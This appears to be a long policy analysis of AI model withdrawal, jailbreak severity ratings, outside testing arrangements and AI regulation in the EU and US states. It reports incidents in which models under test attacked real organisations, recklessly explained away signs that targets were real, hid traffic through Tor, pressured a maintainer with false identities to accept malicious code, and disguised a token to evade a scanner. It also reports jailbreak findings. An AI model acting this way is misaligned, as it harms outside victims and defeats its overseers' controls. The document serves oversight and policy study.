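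A hypothetical finding shows how the criteria work. A researcher spends four months finding a way past a public model's safeguards. The model then finds serious flaws in hospital infusion pump software that no other available model or tool can find. The method works on pumps from several manufacturers but on nothing else. A skilled user needs many attempts to turn a result into a working attack. The researcher tells only the developer.

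| Criterion | When the researcher reports it | After someone posts the method online | After ordinary tools can find the same flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | High | High | Zero |
| Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Low | Low | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with AI it takes to produce an attack | Low | Low | Not scored |
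| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can learn the method | Zero | Full score | Not scored |
| Result | A level based on the sum | A higher sum, and perhaps a higher level | CJS-0 |

The sum sets a minimum level, which the developer may raise if the formula seems to understate the danger, as it might here because patients' lives depend on the pumps. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and getting a model to reproduce a textbook database attack rates CJS-0.

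In the last column of the table, the rating has dropped to its minimum, even though the pumps are no safer than before and more people can now find the flaws. This rating is right for deciding whether to take this model offline, because doing so would no longer help, but it is a bad guide to how urgently someone should repair the pumps. Rating jailbreaks this way also means that those of well-guarded models will receive lower ratings as models with weak safeguards improve, even if nobody fixes anything.

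The rating therefore depends partly on who judges what existing tools can do. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding added nothing to what other models offered, so it would apparently have rated CJS-0. A government that used the same scale but doubted Anthropic's comparison could have rated it higher. The scale would have helped by narrowing the dispute to a question that tests can answer, but it would not have ended the dispute.

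Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. It also objects that a severity score ignores what the model is connected to. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in a system that controls a company's servers. Software security faced the same problem, and after years of setting repair deadlines by severity scores, the US cybersecurity agency CISA switched to a method that also considers, for instance, whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

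CNAS had proposed its own four criteria a few days before Anthropic. Three roughly match Anthropic's and cover how dangerous the results are, how widely the jailbreak works and how many people could obtain it. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an agent working over a long period. Anthropic's draft does not score depth separately, although a jailbreak that stays effective over hours of an agent's work could do much more damage than one that yields a single answer.

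Nobody appears to have adopted Anthropic's scale as an industry standard. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, published version 1.0 of a similar framework in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the forum's framework uses four comparable criteria, each scored from zero to three. Capability gain sets both an upper and a lower limit on the overall rating, so a jailbreak that adds little capability cannot rate highly just because it is easy to find and use. The forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

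A rating also requires someone to report the jailbreak to a person who can act on it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* finds that most AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. It praises the one Anthropic opened for Fable, which lets researchers report without signing a confidentiality agreement and tell other affected companies. But that programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity, so a researcher who found a jailbreak that elicits help with biological weapons would have to report it another way.

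### Who decides that a model may return

O'Brien and colleagues call for an "extremely high bar" before a developer restores a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. They want extensive tests, ideally with outside auditors, and permanent removal if no repair is good enough. But a company that withdraws a model voluntarily also decides for itself when the repair is good enough. OpenAI made that decision itself when it restored internal access to its long-running model after replaying a small set of past failures.

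In the Fable case, the government made the decision. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, seen by Reuters, that lists the conditions Anthropic had accepted. The company would look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these conditions or circumstances changed.

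These are promises about future conduct, and none specifies how well the safeguards must work. Anthropic and CAISI had tested the new classifier, so the government had technical evidence, but the letter as reported does not make the return conditional on a test result. The next developer in this position could not learn from the letter what standard to meet. Anthropic's 99% figure cannot serve as that standard because it covers only the reported technique, whereas CNAS recommends that officials reproduce a jailbreak and its variants.

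The lack of a public standard also made the government's motives harder to judge. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution over national security. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. No European authority took part in the decision, though a customer in Berlin lost a commercial service because of it. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

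CNAS proposes a standing process under CAISI and the National Security Agency. Officials would collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and assess their severity. The government would then choose a response based on the results, ranging from a repair to identity checks to cutting off public access. Testing jailbreaks on other companies' models is the most valuable part, because it would have shown within days whether Anthropic was right about the weaker models.

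The administration has kept its standards for reviewing new models confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had finished the voluntary framework by the start of August but not published it. Companies don't have to disclose the results of a review or even whether they took part. There is good reason to keep test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rule for deciding whether a model passed.

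### Users who depend on the model

A shutdown can harm people who did nothing wrong. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages, losing it without warning could delay treatment. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree in advance with such customers on a fallback, whether an older model, conventional software or human staff, and to contact them first when service stops. They also want contracts to excuse the developer from uptime guarantees in an emergency. Otherwise a company might restore a dangerous model early to avoid paying penalties.

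An older model used as a fallback may accept less text at once, so an application that sends long documents could fail outright. Keeping the service running for a list of approved customers avoids this, but attackers might break into those customers' accounts. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company considers keeping such a list and decides against it for this reason.

By these standards, the Fable suspension was mild. The model had been on sale for three days, about as long as Meta kept its science model Galactica available in 2022. Few customers can have built anything essential on Fable, and Opus 4.8 was available as a replacement. If the order had come a year after release, many more applications would have depended on Fable, and Anthropic would still have had no time to warn their owners.

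The approved partners probably lost more than the public did. For two weeks, and longer in some cases, they could not use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in critical software. Any partner that still had Mythos Preview could presumably have gone back to it, since Anthropic said the order affected no other model. That would have reduced the loss, but it would also have left those partners with a powerful hacking tool, because the order covered two named models rather than every model with a given level of ability.

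### What remains after withdrawal

A thief can still steal the weights of a withdrawn model. Deleting them would remove this risk, and O'Brien and colleagues include deletion among the forms of shutdown. But the developer could then no longer repair the model, use it as a fallback or study what went wrong. Anthropic could not have restored Fable in 19 days if it had deleted the weights. A reasonable compromise is to move the weights to storage that only a few people can access, and to set a date for deciding whether to delete them.

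Finding every copy of a model is also hard. OpenAI found a stray checkpoint of its research prototype four days after ending all use of it. Cloud companies may also hold copies, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers' contracts to require them to carry out corrections.

Employees can usually keep using a withdrawn model. The Fable order was unusual because it also restricted use inside the company, but only by foreign staff. An American researcher at Anthropic could have kept using Fable or Mythos without violating the order.

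Withdrawing a model also does not retrieve the outputs users already have. If someone has used a model to design a dangerous pathogen and sent the design to others, closing the account prevents further designs but does not remove the copies already shared. The same applies to exploit code and lists of unrepaired vulnerabilities.

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because restrictions are largely unenforceable on copies that people have already downloaded. Cloud companies could refuse to host such a model, which would hinder large operations but not someone with suitable machines of their own. Restrictions are just as hard to enforce on leaked copies of a closed model. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a rival's model is stolen and leaked, attackers use it to find ways past a closed model's filters, and the closed model's developer has to withdraw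 its own model.

### Retirement from one product

Companies retire most models for ordinary reasons, such as the cost of running them alongside a successor, and often do so one product at a time. OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT but kept it on the API, so businesses can still use it in their own software. If a business uses it to run a public chatbot, customers may be talking to GPT-5.5 without knowing it.

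This arrangement spares businesses a sudden change, and nothing suggests that OpenAI retired the model because it was dangerous. But it also means that retirement from ChatGPT should not count as a safety measure. GPT-5.5 could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, and according to CNAS, the UK institute took only six hours in April to find a universal jailbreak for it. Even if OpenAI has since blocked that jailbreak, customers can still buy access to the model's abilities.

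Retiring a model from a consumer product can reduce the share of its use that the developer can observe. OpenAI can examine stored conversations in ChatGPT, but some API customers have zero data retention. After GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT, those customers presumably accounted for a larger share of its remaining use. The total risk has probably still fallen, because fewer people use the model.

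## Responsibility shared among developers, testers, cloud hosts and customers

Other organisations besides the developer handle a frontier model, and each takes over some of the controls. Before release, the developer may let a contractor or a government institute test the model in a sandbox that the tester builds. After release, cloud companies sell access to the model and may keep the records. Customers build products on it or train it further, and they decide which tools it can use. The developer still trains the original model and usually runs its classifiers.

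The table shows how this divides the work in five common arrangements. Private contracts settle many of the details, so the fourth column lists the messages that must arrive for a problem to be fixed, whether or not a contract or law requires them.

| Where the model is in use | Who can see its use | Who can stop it | Who must tell whom | Who bears the first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor's test | Contractor sees the network; both can read transcripts | Contractor can close the environment; developer can cut off the model | Whoever finds a fault tells the other, the victims and the contractor's other clients | Outsiders the model reaches |
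| A government institute's test | Institute; developer may have records of requests | Institute or developer | Institute tells the developer and the victims | Outsiders the model reaches |
| Another company's cloud | Developer's classifiers check requests; cloud company may hold the records | Either company | Cloud company passes on evidence; developer passes on warnings and corrections | Customers, or the targets of misuse |
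| A version fine-tuned on the developer's servers | Customer sees its users; developer sees the training data and requests | Customer or developer | Customer reports failures; developer announces changes | Customer and its users |
| A customer's copy of an open-weight model | Customer | Customer | Customer tells its users; developer may not know whom to warn | Customer, its users and outsiders |

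In the first four rows, two organisations can stop the model. This is safer than relying on one, but only if at least one of them is watching. In some of the tests that went wrong in 2026, neither organisation was watching.

### Tests run by a contractor

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a company that several developers hire to measure models' hacking skills, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany a released model.

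Neither company knew about the open connection or monitored the logs closely enough during the tests to discover it. Anthropic found the incidents itself, but only because OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to search 141,006 past test runs. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. The next day it identified the three incidents, which involved six runs, the earliest from April. Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

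The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic (2026) reported in a later assessment. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff came across the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR's planned review of the incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. When the company released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, it already had a record of the model attacking real systems, but nobody had noticed it.

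Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave a model internet access, after which the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed that company's internal systems. Two days after Meta's statement, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked in a letter how Meta detects unusual activity during tests and who may authorise weaker safeguards for them. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model had also compromised an outside organisation during a test with Irregular, and Google confirmed an incident in September.

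#### The contractor's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one scenario, in which a model plays a dishonest employee trying to steal company data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the target company and checked that no real business used it, but they missed a little-known website with the same name. In a few runs, models from several developers attacked the real site.

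Irregular describes this as a single underlying issue, but Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios. All three involved an internet connection and only one involved a shared name, so checking names more carefully would not have prevented the other two.

Monitoring was difficult. Irregular runs thousands of simulations for each model, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong, typically after hundreds of steps. An ordinary security monitor is little help because it flags the attacks that the model is supposed to carry out. To find the real problem, the monitor has to distinguish systems that belong to the exercise from those that don't. However, someone could have run a simpler check before the exercise began by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine.

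Anthropic attributes the open connection partly to a misunderstanding with its contractor, Irregular. Irregular now plans to write down each test's set-up and assumptions and agree them with the customer, which suggests that the two companies had not done this clearly enough before. Either company could have checked the connection, but no one seems to have been assigned to do it.

Several developers used the same contractor, Irregular, which spread the fault but also put Irregular in the best position to recognise a pattern. A developer that found one strange run might have treated it as a single mistake, whereas Irregular could compare runs across customers. Confidentiality limits how much outsiders benefit from this. Irregular waited to publish its account until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, which was fair to them but delayed what outsiders could learn.

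#### How much was the model's fault

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been misinformed about the internet and appeared to believe the real systems were part of the exercise. After further experiments, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It now says its models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

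If the models were honestly mistaken, most of the responsibility lies with whoever left the connection open and whoever wrote the prompt. If they were also reckless, Anthropic has a fault that no contractor could have fixed. The company admits that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The incident required both the open connection and the models' lack of care, since a sealed environment would have contained a reckless model and a more careful model would have stopped when it reached a real system. One of Anthropic's models did stop, but it usually continued when researchers replayed the run, so the company thinks the stop may have been luck.

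### The UK institute's test

*Incident Report* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, in which agents took harmful action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI configured the test itself, so it had no contractor to share the blame with. It deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities.

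Reviewers found 19 actions outside the test's scope across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but concedes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

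Nobody was monitoring the agents' behaviour during the test. On 28 July, three days after the first harmful action, general security software alerted the institute's security team to data leaving through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, much faster than in the contractor's tests. An agent that had not used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

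AISI, the tester, says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough for newer ones.

The dates also suggest a communication gap. Anthropic identified its own three incidents on 24 July, the day before AISI's agents began to misbehave. Its account of whom it notified on 27 July lists only Irregular and the three affected organisations. A warning to everyone testing Mythos 5 without classifiers might have led AISI to close the connection. But AISI did have some public warning, because on 21 July OpenAI had announced its part in the Hugging Face attack.

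### Conditions for resuming outside tests

Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones, but both had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after each test.

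Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, with a connection only to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the test, have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot finish a task look for other ways to complete it.
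- Specify the permitted targets and actions in the prompt.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs, and end the run if it leaves the agreed scope.

The prompt should contain instructions and no claims about the environment. A model told "You do not have internet access" may conclude that any website it reaches is fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the machine is misconfigured.

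The requirement for a solvable exercise addresses a fault in the institute's test, where some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no solution within its scope. This fault only partly explains why agents misbehaved, since some did so even with correct instructions.

These are sensible conditions, and the first would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular. But meeting them will take time, which outside testers already lack. A contractor with 48 hours for thousands of runs may be tempted to shorten the escape test. Anthropic also decides with the tester whether a test can safely use the internet, and a developer that controls internet access can make a test less realistic. It would be better for the tester to decide what it needs to measure and for someone else to confirm that the environment is safe, but no one currently does that check. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed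 the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that evaluators work under contract to the companies they assess, and that no independent regulator checks the test environment.

The practices also did not cover the approved partners who use Mythos 5, for whom Anthropic was still writing equivalent guidance at the end of August. About 200 organisations could use one of the models with similar safeguards removed, which weakens AISI's reassurance to the public that the configurations it tested were not commercially available.

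### Delays in telling those affected

An organisation that does not know about an intrusion cannot change its passwords, check what information has left its systems or warn the people whose records it holds. None of the organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed the attack.

In a case involving OpenAI and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August, and the government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

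| Case | First access | Discovery | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By the time Anthropic published its assessment |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still unreached on 30 July |
| Australian Medicare | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| UK AISI | 25 July | 28 July | GitHub, the site the agents used, before the public report |

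The 84 days combine two delays with different causes. OpenAI discovered the access in August, so detection took between 44 and 74 days and notification took another 10 to 40. Better monitoring would shorten detection. The time to notification depends on how long a company takes to confirm what happened, identify the victim and get approval to disclose it. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would shorten only the notification delay.

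Some delay after discovery is reasonable, since a false report could lead a health agency to shut down a working system. But a company can send a short warning on the first day and correct it later. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after identifying its incidents, when its investigation was at an early stage and its understanding of the causes was partly wrong. The warning still helped organisations that needed to secure their systems.

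The dates do not establish whether the model in the Medicare case was in training, under test or in use by a customer. The access came after OpenAI first saw agents on the internet in late May and before it extended its monitoring in August. Who should have raised the alarm depends on which stage the model was in. During training or testing, only OpenAI would have had a complete record of the model's actions. If a customer had been running the model, the customer would also have had a chance to notice, and OpenAI might have needed the customer's help to reconstruct what happened.

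### Fine-tuned models and cloud hosts

A customer that fine-tunes a model knows what it wanted to change but may lack the skill or the tests to find out what else changed. The developer has the tests but may not know how the customer will use the model.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider, and takes on a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold in European law, which is 10²⁵ calculations for models that the law presumes to pose systemic risk.

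Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For example, a developer might train a model on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and a customer might fine-tune it on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. For the same model, the computing power needed is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the customer would use about 1/300,000 of the original amount. The customer would have to use about 100,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

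The computing-power threshold for deciding when a modifier becomes a model's provider is easy to apply, and it spares thousands of small companies from duties designed for frontier developers. But computing power is a poor measure of a modification's effect on safety, since training on a few dozen harmful examples can weaken a model's refusals. A customer could therefore remove the main protection from an open-weight model without becoming its provider. A better rule might combine the threshold with other criteria, such as whether the modifier intended to remove safeguards.

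A cloud company can suspend a customer's account or switch off the machines without changing the model, but it may not know enough about the model to recognise misuse. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it depends on each cloud company to install the correction. Fable 5's slower return through cloud companies in July only kept a safe version from customers, but an equal delay in applying an urgent restriction would leave a dangerous version running. Contracts should therefore specify how quickly the host must act and whom the developer can call at night.

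### RUSI's access and risk matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has proposed a common way to decide what access outside evaluators may have and who should protect it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and other consultations, with 39 experts in total. Its matrix lists kinds of access, from sending requests to changing the model's weights, and rates how much each contributes to risks such as model theft, jailbreaks and stolen credentials. A rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly.

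Permission to change a model's weights is rated the most dangerous kind of access, with a high risk of tampering, jailbreaks, harmful use and access that continues after it should have ended. Permission to send requests is rated among the least dangerous overall, but its jailbreak risk is still high. A developer can use these ratings to grant an evaluator the access a particular test needs without treating all access as equally risky.

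The paper was published in May, two months before the test incidents became public, and they exposed a weakness in it. In its matrix, the row for the tools and network connections around a model has ratings for two dangers, hidden instructions in outside content and backdoors that let attackers return. Harmful use and accidental exposure are marked as not applicable, yet an accidental network connection led to the attacks in Irregular's tests. Hurel and colleagues omit this danger because they consider mainly what people might do with access to a model and set aside misbehaviour by the model itself. They also exclude open-weight models and government testers, so the matrix does not apply to AISI.

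A second table assigns responsibility for 21 groups of controls. Developers alone are responsible for eight, including every technical control, and share the other 13 with evaluators. This division fits a test on the developer's own servers, but Irregular built the environment for its own tests. Shared responsibility is also a poor remedy for a misunderstanding between two companies. The table would be more useful if it named one organisation to carry out each control and another to check it.

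Several of the controls are still worth adopting. Credentials should expire automatically when a test ends, and a developer should assess an evaluator's security before granting access. Contracts should require evaluators to report a dangerous ability within a set number of hours and should protect researchers who act in good faith from legal action. The paper presents its ratings as indicative and likely to be revised. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops. Their involvement helped make the proposals practical but may also have directed attention towards threats to the companies' property.

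### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An evaluator who works inside a company can see problems that a contractor given only a test environment cannot, such as an alarm that staff dismissed. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents, for example, lets METR examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement's first term is eight weeks. Apollo has more time at OpenAI but less freedom to talk to staff.

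Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR's review, so the review was useful before it started. A company has a reason to check its records more carefully when it expects an outsider to read them.

The evaluators still depend on the company's permission. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but an extension formally requires both sides to agree. An evaluator that hopes to work with a developer again also has a reason to soften its criticism. Publishing the terms of access and the reasons for ending any evaluation early would make this pressure easier to detect. Funding evaluators independently of the companies they assess would also help.

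Security is the other limit. Besides the risk of leaks, Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. They suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of which files each evaluator opens, and access limited to what the work requires. These precautions suit embedded evaluators because someone investigating missed alarms needs to read logs and messages but seldom needs to change the model. In RUSI's matrix, reading evaluation results has a high rating for accidental exposure but a low one for tampering.

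Embedded evaluators also see mainly what happens at the company that admits them. One at Anthropic could have asked why nobody was reading the transcripts from Irregular's tests, but might not have known how Irregular had connected its machines and could not have seen AISI's network. Someone would still have to inspect the places where outside testing happens, and the contractor's other customers would need to hear the result.

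## What regulators can require at each stage

Embedded evaluators, contractors and government institutes see only what a developer agrees to show them. A law can require more, and it binds companies that would rather not take part. But a legal duty begins only when some event triggers it, and the choice of event largely determines which part of a model's life the law covers. Legislators have used five kinds of event:

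- Training above a threshold: the developer uses more than a set amount of computing power. This trigger comes early and is easy to measure, but computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.
- Internal use: employees start to rely on the model. Experiments turn gradually into daily work, so the starting date is hard to fix.
- Placing on the market: outsiders first get access. Regulators can easily see this happen, but employees may have used the model for months by then.
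- A material change: the developer alters the model significantly. Someone has to decide which changes are significant, and so far that is usually the developer.
- An incident: something goes wrong, or the developer finds out that it has.

### Three gaps in the rules of 2025

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how four sets of rules treat a model that only its developer uses: the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate. The paper identifies three gaps, each of which appears to some degree in all four.

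One gap is that it is unclear how far the rules reach models used only inside a company. Under the Senate bill, developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, even for an internal model. But the bill enforces this by banning deployment, which it defines as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would have little effect on a company that never released the model. The two state laws explicitly mention internal use, but they require a risk review only before a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, and neither defines the word.

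Another gap is that assessments describe a model at one moment. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company judged each change immaterial, it has not had to disclose any of them. Internal models are especially likely to change between assessments because no customer needs a stable version and staff can split one model into several variants that develop separately.

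The last gap is that regulators lack information. They can learn about a public model from users' complaints and researchers' tests, but these don't exist for an internal model. An agency with the power to demand documents must already know which company to ask and what to ask for. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

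The lack of information is probably the most serious of the three, because it would undermine efforts to fix the other two. A precise definition of "extensive" use would help little if nobody outside the company could tell how much its employees used the model.

The comparison dates from January 2026 and is partly out of date. Its account of the RAISE Act already reflects an amendment that the governor signed on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Since then, Illinois has passed a law that makes outside audits compulsory, which none of the four sets of rules did. The European Commission has also gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

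### The European Union

The AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will reach it, so this duty can arise before training ends.

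The code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, supplies the details. Signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, including development. They give the Commission a detailed Model Report when they place the model on the market, and update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, for instance through new tools or more computing power for each answer. They must also make a first report of a serious incident within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

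Whether internal use counts is a matter of interpretation. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but its definition of scope mentions general-purpose models only in connection with the market. Under one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most internal models, since employees normally use a model with tools and connections to company computers. The exemption for systems built solely for scientific research should not protect a model that speeds up commercial development.

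This reading is plausible, but no court has tested it. It also conflicts with their finding that, for purely internal models, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework, because the Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. If internal use counts as going on the market, the report should be due then too. Even on the broad reading, the use must take place in the EU, so an American developer might avoid the duty by keeping an unreleased model away from its European offices.

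Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act allow it to demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal and recall are remedies for products on sale, and it is much less clear how they would apply to a model that only employees use.

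### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and most of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

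They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test protects small companies, but it works poorly for internal use. If an investor gave a new company $5 billion to build a model solely for its own research, the company would have no sales, so it would not count as large. The law would therefore not require it to publish a safety framework or report on the risks of internal use.

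#### Frameworks and regular reports

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of internal use, including a model getting around human oversight. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

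The duty to have a framework still has some force, because New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own. This makes a voluntary promise binding, at least until the company changes it, after which the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer that weakened its framework on 25 June and released a model on 1 July could wait until 25 July to tell the public. Companies can also write a cautious document for the regulator and use another for their real decisions. As thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

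A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. An existing system card can serve as the report. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so the duty begins when the first partner gets access, even if general release comes later. Giving someone a model mainly to evaluate or develop it does not count as deployment, so the tests at Irregular and the UK institute would not have required a transparency report.

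Large developers send a state agency a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, though a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. The agency receives the developer's conclusions without the test data behind them, so it cannot easily check them.

#### Incidents

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). New York and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule but otherwise allow only 72 hours, starting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

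The definition of a critical safety incident matters more than these deadlines. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. Only one category requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

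Few of the incidents of 2026 clearly meet this definition. Nobody died in the Hugging Face intrusion, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. OpenAI's long-running model disguised a token to get it past a scanner, which looks like deception to defeat a control, but OpenAI could argue that a model trying to copy answers to a task does not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European code seems more likely to cover the Hugging Face intrusion, because a serious cybersecurity breach is enough, even if the model is never released.

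If a developer's model attacks an organisation, the New York and Illinois acts do not require the developer to tell that organisation, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may. In the Australian Medicare case, reporting to a state agency within 72 hours would not by itself have informed the Australian government. The agencies may pass reports to other authorities, but the reports are exempt from disclosure under public records laws. The public will instead get annual reports with anonymised totals, starting in January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

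#### Registration, whistleblowers and audits

States have tried different ways to get the information they lack. New York requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew their registration every two years. The register will show regulators which companies to ask for information, but not which models those companies have.

California protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates on the investigation. Kwon and Casper think these employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations inside a company. However, the protection they describe covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A researcher on another team who notices agents exchanging messages on an improvised board might not qualify. Illinois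 uses the same definition of a covered employee, while New York's act has no equivalent provision.

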